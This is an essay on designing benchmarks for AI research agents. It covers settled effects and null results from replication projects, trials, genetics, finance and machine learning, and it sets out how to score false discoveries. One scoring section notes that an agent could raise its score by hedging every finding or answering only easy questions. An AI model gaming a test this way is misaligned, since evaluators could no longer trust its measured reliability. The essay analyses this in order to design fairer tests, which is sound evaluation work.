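Evaluators should judge whether the data are precise enough from the standard error, not from whether the estimate came out as expected. About 5% of datasets with no true effect will show a significant one by chance. Removing these would make the negative controls easier than open questions and the measured false positive rate too low. For an equivalence margin of 0.10, a standard error of 0.034 or less gives at least an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true effect is zero. For a positive control, a true effect of four times the standard error is a sensible minimum, because only about 2% of datasets would then fail to show a significant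 effect.

### How far competent analysts agree

Competent people can reach different answers even with adequate data. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and gave the original data for each claim to at least five analysts, who worked independently. The analysts produced 504 reanalyses. They first reached a conclusion using whatever methods they thought best. They then produced a single statistical result for comparison with the published one, following instructions that could specify the sample or the measure but never the model.

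Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Other researchers had checked that the analyses were acceptable. Effect sizes agreed much less well. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original Cohen's *d*, and 57% were within 0.20. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the original results.

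About two-thirds of these human analysts would fail a test that required them to match a published estimate to within 0.05. Grading agents on the verdict is fairer. Where the size of the effect matters, an evaluator can accept any estimate within the range that competent analysts produce.

The project's results also support leaving out disputed questions. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims (this is separate from the 34% figure for effect sizes). If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, five out of five would agree for only about 22 claims. Disagreement is therefore concentrated in certain claims, and an evaluator can find many of them by giving the data to a few analysts beforehand. However, a panel of five is small enough that if 20% of competent analysts would reject a claim, all five would still support it about a third of the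 time.

Nearly half of the claims based on experiments had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of those based on observational data, probably because experiments leave analysts fewer choices. A test using only undisputed experiments would be easy to grade but would show little about how an agent handles messier data.

The analysts behind these figures could see the original paper, which may have biased them towards its answer, although some may have wanted to find something new. Each claim rested on one significant result from one study, so the original paper may have been wrong in some of the disagreements. Because Aczel and colleagues chose only positive claims, their results don't show how often analysts would agree about a null result.

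### Admitting and retiring questions

Before a question enters the test, the evaluator should be able to tick off the following:

- The question names the treatment or exposure, the comparison, the outcome and the population, and says whether it is about cause or association.
- The evaluator fixed the margin before looking up the estimates.
- The evidence comes mainly from studies whose publication did not depend on their results, and leaves out the study that first made the claim.
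- For a positive control, at least two independent teams have replicated the effect, and the 90% interval of the pooled estimate lies entirely beyond the margin.
- For a negative control, the interval lies entirely inside the margin, still does so when the margin is a fifth smaller, and the effect varies little between sites.
- The data given to the agent are precise enough for the verdict in the key.
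- At least five analysts who did not know the key have tried the question, and they did not split. If they all agreed with one another against the key, the evaluator has found out why. A chance association is a reason to keep a negative control, while a mistake in the key is not.
- The record gives the date, the sources and the kind of new evidence that would reopen the question.

Because evidence changes, the evaluator also needs a rule for removing questions. A question should be removed when new evidence moves the pooled interval across the margin, when a study that the answer key depends on is found to be seriously flawed, or when a sound reanalysis of the agent's data overturns the expected verdict. A positive control that is removed should not automatically become a negative control. Ego depletion, for example, would have been removed as soon as large replications cast doubt on it,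 and could return as a negative control only after passing the equivalence test. After removing a question, the evaluator should recalculate the scores of every agent that answered it, because otherwise the scores of older and newer agents will be based on different questions.

Agents' answers can prompt a review of the answer key but should not decide its outcome. If evaluators recheck only the questions on which a strong agent was marked wrong, they will correct the errors in the key that lower its score and leave the ones that raise it. They should also recheck an equal number of questions on which it was marked right, without telling the reviewers which are which.

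## Fields that can supply settled questions

Few fields have enough questions that meet these criteria to fill a test, because researchers rarely get funding for a large study of something an earlier study seemed to answer. Psychology has the most ready-made questions. Genetics, medicine, finance and machine learning also have some, but each has its own problems.

### Psychology

Groups of psychologists have run identical protocols in dozens of laboratories and published the results whatever the outcome. The first Many Labs project, *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014), tested 13 published effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. The third (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) tested ten more effects on roughly 3,000 people. The table gives results from both as Cohen's *d*, with 90% intervals calculated from the published estimates and sample sizes.

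| Claim | People | Original *d* | Replication *d* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number that is far too high or too low shifts guesses of Mount Everest's height (anchoring) | 5,627 | 0.93 | 2.23 | 2.17 to 2.29 |
| People name a word's color more slowly when the word spells another color (Stroop) | 3,337 | 2.04 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| People take fewer risks when a choice mentions lives saved instead of lives lost | 6,271 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
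| Imagining a friendly contact with a Muslim stranger makes people more willing to meet one | 6,336 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.17 |
| Seeing the US flag makes Americans more conservative | 4,896 | 0.50 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| Seeing a faint picture of money makes people endorse the social system | 6,333 | 0.80 | −0.02 | −0.06 to 0.02 |
| Thinking about a warm personality makes a room seem warmer | 3,119 | 0.86 | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.07 |
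| Feeling powerful makes people worse at taking another's perspective | 2,969 | 0.77 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Holding something heavier makes an issue seem more important | 2,285 | 0.59 | 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.09 |

The first three rows can supply positive controls. Anchoring and Stroop were significant in every sample, and the framing effect was significant in 86% of them. The last five rows all pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10, but only the flag, money and warmth results also pass at 0.08. Imagined contact belongs in neither group because its interval includes 0.10.

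These null results suit an agent test much better than ingrowing nails do. Journals published all the claims, so an agent cannot dismiss them as absurd. The effects of the flag and the money also varied no more between samples than expected by chance, so opposite effects are unlikely to be cancelling out.

For anchoring, the evaluator has to copy the question from the replication, because an answer key based on the original estimate would mark a correct analysis of the replication's data as wrong. The original figure of 0.93 averages 15 estimation tasks, in which people first judged whether the true value was above or below the anchor. Klein and colleagues used four of those tasks and skipped that step. A LessWrong post, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, points out that they instead told people which side of the anchor the true value was on, which may be why the effect grew.

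More settled questions are available than the table shows. *Many labs 2* (2018) tested 28 findings on 15,305 people, and 15 of them were significant in the original direction. This brings the total across the three projects to 29 significant effects out of 51. The other 22 are candidates for negative controls once an evaluator has run the equivalence tests. A searchable atlas of replications, which includes FORRT's entry *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, can help evaluators find more. The outcome recorded for that entry came from the paper's abstract, so the evaluator still has to read the full paper.

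An agent can work from the raw data. *Data from Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) describes the open files from the first project, which include every replication and the participants' demographic details. Analyzing a file of this size should cost about as much as the agent runs described earlier, between $2 and $10. Running the experiment again would cost far more because it needs human participants.

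The main weakness is that the analyses are easy. Klein and colleagues deliberately chose short studies, nearly all with two conditions, so a competent agent can answer most of the questions with one comparison of means. An evaluator can make the task harder by providing the whole file and asking a broader question. In the flag study, for example, the original researchers suggested that characteristics of participants, such as how strongly they identified as American, might change the effect. Five tests of such characteristics gave p-values of 0.48, 0.80, 0.62, 0.07 and 0.05. An agent biased toward positive results could cite the last two as evidence that the effect depends on the participant, although together they explained almost none of the variation.

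### Ego depletion

Ego depletion, the idea that using willpower depletes it, doesn't qualify as a negative control, although it may seem an obvious one. Vohs and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested it in 36 laboratories on 3,531 people and found a non-significant effect of 0.06. The 95% interval ran from −0.02 to 0.14, so the 90% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.13, which doesn't rule out an effect larger than a margin of 0.10.

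Their Bayesian analysis doesn't change this. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.30. That is evidence against a moderate effect, but it provides little evidence about one of 0.10. The team had also excluded nearly a third of the participants under rules fixed in advance. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant.

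Psychologists still disagree about the evidence for ego depletion. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* did not find the effect in data from the third Many Labs project. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the 36-laboratory test does not settle whether the effect exists. Baumeister, who helped create the theory, defends it in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* as one of the most replicated findings in social psychology.

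In a newer experiment, reported in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual short task with 30 to 40 minutes of demanding work. They found effects of 0.31 to 0.35 in 14 samples totalling 2,078 people, with no detectable variation between samples. Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, finds the result convincing but thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for a century. He thinks it does not support the hundreds of older studies that used tasks of 5 to 10 minutes.

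Both readings fit the numbers, so an evaluator who asks only whether "ego depletion" exists will penalise some agents for a reasonable answer. The long task could become a positive control once an independent team has repeated it. The short task needs a larger study before it can be a negative control.

### Precognition

Psychology has a very precise null result for an effect that most scientists consider impossible, the ability to sense future events. The psychologist Daryl Bem reported in 2011 that people had this ability. Participants in his experiment guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer chose the side at random. When the picture was erotic, they guessed correctly in 53.1% of 1,560 trials.

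*Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs and colleagues, 2023) describes the Transparent Psi Project, which repeated the experiment in ten laboratories. A panel that included Bem and other parapsychologists approved the protocol in advance. The software sent each guess straight to a public archive, and outside auditors checked the procedure. Before starting, the team decided that a success rate below 51% would count as no meaningful effect. The 2,115 participants guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 trials, and the 99.75% confidence interval ran from 49.11 to 50.67%.

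Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, then ran three more replications with the same procedures:

| Replication | Trials | Correct guesses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 37,836 | 49.48% | 0.26 |
| Second | 127,000 | 49.65% | 0.14 |
| Third | 217,800 | 50.07% | 0.11 |

The first result suggested that people guess slightly worse than chance. The team designed the second replication to test that idea, and its result was significant at p = 0.013. The third, with even more trials, found no significant effect. Weighted by trials, the average rate of correct guesses across the three is 49.87%, with a 90% interval from about 49.74 to 50.01%.

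The second replication is a useful test item. An agent that sees only its data and runs an ordinary significance test will report an effect. But the 90% interval, about 49.4 to 49.9%, lies well within one percentage point of chance, so "no effect" is the right verdict if the task states that one point is the margin.

Walleczek and colleagues also designed a control in which a random number generator, instead of a person, produced the guesses. Data from such runs would make an even safer null result, since nobody claims the generator has precognition.

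### Parapsychology as a control group

Some writers see parapsychology as a negative control for science. Allan Crossman, in *Parapsychology*, argues that parapsychologists use much the same experiments and statistics as other scientists and still get positive results, even though the effects they study do not exist. Their success rate is therefore a rough estimate of how often ordinary methods can produce positive results when there is no real effect. Slate Star Codex's *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* (2014) compares parapsychology to the placebo group in a drug trial, which other fields should have to outperform just as a drug must outperform a placebo.

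Parapsychology is useful for testing agents because it has a large published literature with many positive findings and, very probably, no real effect behind them. In *Feeling the future*, Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016) combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries and concluded that precognition is real. Few other fields have a meta-analysis of that size whose conclusion is so likely to be wrong. An evaluator could give an agent these experiments and see whether it reaches the same conclusion or notices the selective publication and flexible analysis that critics blame for the result.

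Parapsychologists don't accept that the effects they study are absent. Kekecs and colleagues say that their study cannot rule out extrasensory perception in general, and conclude only that this experiment is unlikely to reveal it. The question should therefore be about the curtain experiment, not about psychic powers. One of the ten laboratories belonged to Patrizio Tressoldi, a co-author of the 2016 meta-analysis, so the data did not come only from sceptics.

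The other objection comes from a comment on Crossman's essay, *parapsychology the control group for science*. The commenter wrote that parapsychologists make a poor control group because part of their job is to show that their subject exists, whereas biologists don't have to prove that life exists. This is a fair criticism of using parapsychology to estimate error rates in other sciences. It matters much less in an agent test, where the evaluator measures the agent's errors and relies on parapsychologists only for their data.

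A bigger problem is that an agent can answer "no effect" because precognition contradicts physics. To test the agent's analysis, the evaluator can rename the columns so that the file seems to come from an ordinary perception experiment, in which people might well do better than chance. The data then provide a believable and extremely precise null. The evaluator must also remove any description of when the computer chose the side, since that would reveal that the experiment tested precognition.

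### Genetics

Genetics has both effects and null results for the same disease. Starting in the 1990s, researchers published hundreds of studies of "candidate genes" that seemed biologically relevant to depression, such as the gene for the protein that recycles serotonin. Many of these studies had positive results. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression Across Multiple Large Samples* (Border, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) tested the 18 most studied of these genes in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. It found no clear evidence that any of the commonly studied variants affected depression, either directly or in combination with experiences such as childhood abuse. As a set, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

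Genome-wide studies, which test millions of variants rather than a few chosen in advance, have been far more reliable. In *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations*, the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium (2025) compared 688,808 people with depression to more than four million without it. An evaluator who wants an effect that is easier to see can use the *FTO* gene. In *A common variant in the FTO gene*, Frayling, Timpson and colleagues (2007) studied 38,759 people and found that adults with two copies of one variant weighed about 3 kg more than those with none.

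Many consortia publish summary files with an estimate and a standard error for every variant. An agent can download one and check a candidate in minutes, for a dollar or two. The agent can still make the early researchers' mistake. If it looks up 100 variants in candidate genes and accepts anything with p below 0.05, it will report about five effects by chance. The accepted threshold for a genome-wide study is 5 × 10⁻⁸.

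Summary files leave little to analyze, though, and getting the individual records behind them usually requires an application and often a fee. Null results also need careful wording. Thousands of variants influence depression, each changing the odds by a few percent at most, and larger samples could easily reveal one inside a candidate gene. If the confidence interval supports it, "This variant changes the odds of depression by less than 5%" is therefore a much safer answer key than "This gene has no effect on depression."

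### Medicine

Large randomised trials supply some of the best evidence for both kinds of control. RECOVERY, a British trial, tested several treatments on hospital patients with COVID-19. *Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (2021) reported that 22.9% of 2,104 patients given the steroid dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of 4,321 given usual care, a rate ratio of 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93). *Effect of Hydroxychloroquine in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (2020) reported that 27.0% of 1,561 patients given hydroxychloroquine died, compared with 25.0% of 3,155 given usual care, a ratio of 1.09 (0.97 to 1.23).

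Hydroxychloroquine is a good negative control if the evaluator asks whether it prevents deaths, but not if the evaluator asks whether it affects them. The 90% interval for the mortality ratio runs from about 0.99 to 1.20, which rules out almost any reduction in deaths but not a 20% increase.

Manson, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Vitamin D Supplements and Prevention of Cancer and Cardiovascular Disease*, reported on VITAL, a trial in which 25,871 Americans took vitamin D or a placebo for a median of 5.3 years. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, was 0.96 for cancer (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.06) and 0.97 for major cardiovascular events (0.85 to 1.12). An answer key that said "vitamin D does nothing" would be unsafe, because these results don't cover other diseases. In the same trial, Hahn, Cook and colleagues (2022) found 22% fewer cases of autoimmune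 disease with vitamin D, though the interval only just excluded no effect (*Vitamin D and marine omega 3 fatty acid supplementation and incident autoimmune disease*).

The main obstacle is getting access to trial records, which contain private medical information. Investigators usually release them only to researchers who apply with a research plan. An evaluator who gets access may still not be allowed to send the records to a commercial model.

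There are exceptions, and one of them suits this purpose very well. The International Stroke Trial gave 19,435 stroke patients aspirin, the blood thinner heparin, both or neither. Sandercock, Niewada and Członkowska (2011), in *The International Stroke Trial database*, released the individual records for anyone to use. The same file contains a positive and a negative control:

- Aspirin reduced new strokes caused by blocked arteries in the first two weeks from 3.9% to 2.8%. The difference is about four times its standard error, so a correct analysis will nearly always find it.
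- Heparin made no difference to how many patients were dead or dependent on others after six months. The figure was 62.9% with or without it, and the 90% interval for the difference is about 1.1 percentage points either way.

Heparin prevented some strokes from blocked arteries and caused about as many from bleeding. An agent that reports either effect is right, so the question has to ask specifically about the outcome at six months.

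Analyzing a trial like this costs a few dollars. It is also fairly easy, because randomisation removes most of the bias that makes ordinary medical records difficult to analyze. For harder questions, evaluators can use the drug-outcome pairs that drug-safety researchers assembled.

### Finance

Economists have proposed dozens of variables that are supposed to predict whether stocks will outperform safe government debt. Welch and Goyal (2008), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the best known, including dividend yields and interest rates. An investor who used them would generally have done no better than one who assumed the future would match the historical average. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, added 29 variables from 26 later papers. More than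 a third were no longer significant even in the data used to fit them. Of the rest, half performed poorly on later data. A small number still worked reasonably well.

The data are public and small, and a run costs a few dollars. But most of these failures are closer to failed replications than to settled null results. Liu notes that even a real but weak predictor can perform worse than the historical average over 360 months.

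A predictor that explains 1% of the variation in monthly returns has a correlation of 0.1 with them. The standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of months. The evaluator needs 1,600 months of data, or 133 years, for the effect to be four times its standard error, but the usual US monthly series begins in 1926. In Liu's simulated samples of 700 months, a standard regression test, corrected for the number of predictors, detected a relationship of this strength only 56% of the time.

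Null results are just as hard to establish. If the true correlation is zero, ruling out a correlation of 0.1 takes about 72 years of data, which is feasible. But *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008) argues that much weaker predictors can still be worth money to investors, and ruling out a correlation of 0.05 would take nearly 290 years.

Other effects in finance are stronger. Large price movements tend to follow other large movements (volatility clustering), and an agent can see this in almost any long series of daily prices. In *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, Jegadeesh and Titman (1993) found that between 1965 and 1989, US shares with high returns over the previous six months went on to beat those with low returns by about 12% a year.

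Effects on returns can also weaken once investors learn about them and trade on them. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) followed 97 published predictors and found that their returns were 58% lower after publication. A positive control from this field needs fixed dates, since the right answer for 1965 to 1989 may be wrong for 2015 to 2025. Simulated return series are better than historical ones for nulls.

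### Machine learning

In machine learning, an agent can run the whole experiment itself, from writing the training code to measuring the result, so the test covers design as well as analysis. Evaluators can also make the results more precise by training each model again with different random seeds.

Some effects are large enough to see in one or two runs. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) reports results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images. The network misclassified 13.63% of the test images when trained on the original images, and 6.41% when the images were also shifted and mirrored during training. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that adding shortcuts that let information skip layers cut a 34-layer network's error on ImageNet, a much larger image collection,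 from 28.54% to 25.03%.

The null results come from claimed improvements that disappeared when researchers compared the methods fairly. For example, papers on metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, had reported large advances over several years, often more than doubling the accuracy of older methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) gave old and new methods the same network and the same amount of searching for good training settings, and found that the improvements were marginal at best.

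In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) did the same for methods meant to train language models faster, including skipping layers, choosing the most useful training examples and using new optimizers (the rules that adjust a model's weights after each step). They gave each method the same computing budget. The gains vanished against an ordinary baseline whose learning rate, the size of each adjustment, had fallen to zero by the end of the budget. A model usually improves noticeably as its learning rate falls, so a baseline stopped before the rate reaches zero looks worse than it is, and almost any new method can seem to beat it.

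An agent can easily make the same mistakes. If it spends 50 trial runs tuning the new method but uses default settings for the old one, it will probably report an improvement. These nulls therefore test whether the agent compares methods fairly, which a file of finished data cannot test.

Evaluators should run their own equivalence test, because "marginal at best" is not the result of one. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and a difference under 0.3 points is too small to matter. If the methods don't differ, eight runs of each give about an 80% chance of showing equivalence. At half an hour per run, the 16 runs take eight hours on one graphics card. A margin of 0.1 points would require 69 runs of each method for the same chance.

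### Whether a machine-learning null holds at another scale

A null result in machine learning applies to a particular model size and amount of training data. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" reports that adding shortcut connections helped a 34-layer network a great deal but barely changed the error of an 18-layer network, which was 27.94% without them and 27.88% with them. A researcher with only enough compute for the smaller network would have concluded that shortcuts, an important idea in modern machine learning, made no difference.

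Effects can also shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers after carefully tuning each one. On models with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the best were about 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer, AdamW. On models with 1.2 billion parameters, they were only 1.1 times as fast. Earlier papers had claimed speedups of up to 2 times.

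Their largest model was small by current standards, and the trend may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. Researchers at Moonshot AI reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that one of these optimizers, Muon, needed about half as much computation as AdamW on larger models. The two teams used different models and tuned their baselines differently. Until the disagreement is resolved, an evaluator should not use Muon's benefit at large scale as either kind of control.

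Before writing the answer key, the evaluator should run the comparison at the scale where the agent will work, with the same model size, dataset, computing budget and amount of tuning. The task should state all four. An agent that finds no benefit from shortcuts at 18 layers is right. If it goes on to say that shortcuts don't help neural networks, its experiment cannot support that claim, and the grader should mark the claim separately.

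Language-model training needs the most compute of these fields. Training a small image classifier takes minutes to hours, but Kaddour and colleagues gave each language-model run up to 24 hours on a single graphics card. Comparing two methods with eight seeds each at that length would take 384 hours, before any tuning. Agents with small compute budgets will often have too few runs to support any verdict except "cannot tell".

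### Comparing the fields

The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of how likely an agent is to know the answers already.

| Field | Supply of effects | Supply of nulls | Strength of the nulls | Open data | Cost of a run | Fame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, multi-laboratory | About 29 in Many Labs | Up to 22, before equivalence tests | Good, often within 0.10 | Yes | A few dollars | High |
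| Precognition | None | Few experiments, many trials | Very good | Yes | A few dollars | Very high unless disguised |
| Genetics | Thousands, mostly tiny | Many single variants | Very good for named variants | Summary files yes, individual records rarely | A few dollars | High for well-known genes |
| Medicine | Many | Many | Good for the exact outcome | Seldom | A few dollars | High |
| Finance | Few strong ones | Many failures, few true nulls | Weak | Yes | A few dollars | High for standard predictors |
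| Machine learning | Many | Moderate | As good as the budget allows, at one scale | Yes, and the agent can make more | From under a dollar to hundreds | Moderate |

The Many Labs data are the best choice for a first test. They include both effects and nulls from the same laboratories, in the same format and with similar sample sizes, so an agent cannot use those features to tell them apart. The International Stroke Trial adds an effect and a null from medicine with almost no extra work, and the precognition data add a very precise null if the evaluator disguises them.

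An agent that fails on these has a serious problem, since most of the analyses are simple, but passing them is less impressive. The next step should be small machine-learning experiments, where the agent has to design a fair comparison and has many more ways to fool itself. Genetics is useful for testing how an agent handles thousands of simultaneous comparisons. Historical stock returns should come later, because an evaluator will seldom know whether an agent that disagrees with the answer key is wrong.

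## Scoring false discoveries and missed effects

An evaluator should decide how verdicts become scores before any agent runs, because anyone who chooses afterwards will be tempted to pick the scoring rule that suits them. The same answers can produce very different scores. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 228 firearm examiners judged whether fired cartridge cases came from the same gun. In 900 of the comparisons, the researchers knew that the guns were different. The examiners correctly ruled out a match in 572 of these, wrongly declared a match in 5, and called the other 323 inconclusive. Their accuracy on these comparisons is 99% if the inconclusive answers are left out and 64% if they are kept in the total.

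The scoring plan should specify which part of the report counts as the verdict, what happens when a run crashes, which score decides whether the agent passes, and the pass mark. It also needs a rule for hedged wording such as "suggestive evidence of an effect". Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, criticised a study of handwriting examiners for counting a wrong answer as an error only if the examiner was definite. Under such a rule, an agent that hedged every finding would have a false positive rate of zero. The simplest solution is to make the agent choose one verdict from a fixed list and grade that choice.

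The evaluator can still run further analyses afterwards if the report labels them as exploratory. Liu, for example, specified the main tests of the agents' false positive rates in advance and marked several later comparisons as exploratory.

### Two verdicts or three

If the only verdicts are "effect" and "no effect", an agent with weak data has to guess. Even when "cannot tell" is available, the scoring may discourage it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that if a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance.

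The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative controls, an agent that always answered "effect" would then average −4 points per question, while one that always answered "cannot tell" would average 0.

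A points system is useful when a leaderboard needs a single number, but the total depends on the mix of controls and hides which kind of error the agent makes. It is more informative to count each verdict separately:

| Verdict | Positive control | Negative control | Data too weak to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Detection | False positive | Overclaim |
| No effect | Missed effect | Correct null | Overclaim |
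| Cannot tell | Undecided, lowers the detection rate | Undecided, neither a false positive nor a correct null | Correct |

The last column needs its own score.

Forensic scientists disagree about whether to include inconclusive decisions in the total when calculating error rates. In the handwriting study, examiners made 3,713 decisions and wrongly attributed samples by different people to the same writer in 114 of them, or 3.1%. Kukucka wanted to drop the inconclusive decisions, which would raise the rate to 3.6%. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered that an inconclusive decision counts as neither an error nor a correct answer, but kept such decisions in the total.

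The two rates defined earlier follow Hicklin's rule, which is safer for scoring agents. Guyll and colleagues compare a technique that identifies all of 100 true matches with one that identifies only one and calls the other 99 inconclusive. If the inconclusive answers don't count, both techniques have a detection rate of 100%. An agent could likewise raise its score by answering only the easiest questions.

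A "cannot tell" answer may still be informative. The firearm examiners were inconclusive on 36% of the pairs from different guns but only 6.5% of the pairs from the same gun, so an inconclusive answer raised the odds that the guns were different more than fivefold. If an agent answers "cannot tell" much more often on negative controls than on positive ones, its users can treat that answer as weak evidence against an effect. Users can only see this difference if the evaluator publishes the full table of counts.

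### The rates and what they imply

With *a* for the false positive rate and *d* for the detection rate, two more formulas cover most of what an evaluator needs:

- Balanced accuracy = (*d* + 1 − *a*) / 2
- False discovery rate = (1 − *q*)*a* / ((1 − *q*)*a* + *qd*), where *q* is the share of tested effects that are real

Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of control equal weight, however many there are of each. An agent that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Some evaluators use *d* − *a* instead, which ranks agents identically because it equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) scores automated checks for unoriginal research proposals this way, subtracting the false alarm rate from the rate of correct rejections.

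The false discovery rate can rank agents differently. Consider two hypothetical agents, one permissive and one strict, that each test 1,000 possible effects:

| | Permissive agent | Strict agent |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 45% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.5% | 70% |
| If 500 effects are real: true reports, false reports | 375, 150 | 225, 25 |
| False discovery rate | 29% | 10% |
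| If 100 effects are real: true reports, false reports | 75, 270 | 45, 45 |
| False discovery rate | 78% | 50% |

The permissive agent has slightly better balanced accuracy, but a much larger share of its findings are false. When only a tenth of the tested effects are real, more than three in four of its findings are false.

In that case, an effect the strict agent reports is no more likely to be true than false, even though the agent's false positive rate is only 5%. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives a more extreme example, a system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight at the 5% level. If none of the hypotheses is true, the system will still report about 100 effects, all of them false.

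An evaluator cannot take *q* from the test, because there it depends only on how many controls of each kind were included. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) explains that the relevant share is the one among hypotheses people actually choose to test, so it depends on how ambitious a field is. Since nobody knows this share for open questions, the evaluator should report the false discovery rate for several values of *q*. Guyll and colleagues did the equivalent for firearm examination, where the share of true matches in real casework is also unknown. Most findings are false when *q* is below *a*/(*a* + *d*), so it also helps to report this threshold, which is 29% for the permissive agent and 10% for the strict one.

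Which agent is better depends on how the benefit of finding a real effect compares with the harm of a false report. When a tenth of the effects are real, the permissive agent finds 30 more of them than the strict agent but also makes 225 more false reports, so it is worth using only if the benefit of each real finding is at least 7.5 times the harm of each false report. When half are real, it finds 150 more and makes 125 more false reports, and the required ratio falls to about 0.8. A laboratory that can check each finding with a cheap experiment might therefore prefer the permissive agent, while one that needs a clinical trial for each check would not.

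### Comparing detection at the same false positive rate

An agent can detect more effects just by accepting weaker evidence. To tell whether one agent is better than another at distinguishing real effects from noise, the evaluator has to compare their detection rates at the same false positive rate.

Suppose each agent reduces its evidence to a normally distributed score and reports an effect when the score passes a cut-off. If the permissive agent raised its cut-off until its false positive rate fell to 5%, it would detect only about 33% of real effects, compared with the strict agent's 45% at that rate. If the strict agent lowered its cut-off to allow a false positive rate of 30%, it would detect about 84%, compared with the permissive agent's 75%. The strict agent is therefore better at telling effects from noise, even though its balanced accuracy is lower.

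An agent doesn't have an adjustable cut-off, but a conventional statistical test does. Liu used this to compare agents with a regression test on simulated stock returns:

1. Measure the agent's false positive rate on data with no effect.
2. Adjust the test's significance level until it gives the same false positive rate.
3. Compare how often the agent and the adjusted test detect an effect that is present.

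Without matching, Claude Opus 5.5 seemed better than the regression test at its ordinary 5% level, detecting 74% of the strongest effects compared with the test's 56%. After matching, with the test's level set on 8,000 newly simulated datasets, the agent's detection rate was 10 percentage points lower than the test's (95% interval from 21 lower to 2 higher). When Liu instead set the level on the 80 datasets the agent had analysed, the agent's rate was 6 points higher (from 6 lower to 14 higher). Neither result shows a clear difference.

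The two results differ partly because the 80 datasets were unusually misleading. In 51% of them, at least one predictor was significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple tests, compared with 39% in the larger simulation. Setting the level on the agent's own datasets makes the comparison fairer but less precise than setting it on the larger simulation, so both are worth doing.

Matching false positive rates does not work for an agent with no false positives, since no useful significance level gives a rate of exactly zero. The conventional test must also suit the problem. Liu's test directly examined the one predictor that could be real, so the agents had little room to do better. A simple regression would be much easier to beat on a question that calls for judgement about confounders or data quality.

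### How many controls

If an agent makes no false positives on *n* negative controls, the 95% upper limit on its true false-positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses this formula for medical side effects. For 20 controls, the limit is about 14%, so an agent with a perfect score could still be wrong about one time in seven. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 controls without a false positive. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a common shortcut, which is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

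Even a good agent may fail a test that allows no mistakes. With a true false positive rate of 2%, it has only about a 30% chance of getting through 59 controls without one. The evaluator can allow some errors by using more questions:

| False positives allowed | Negative controls needed to rule out 5% | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
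| 4 | 181 | 70% |
| 6 | 234 | 81% |

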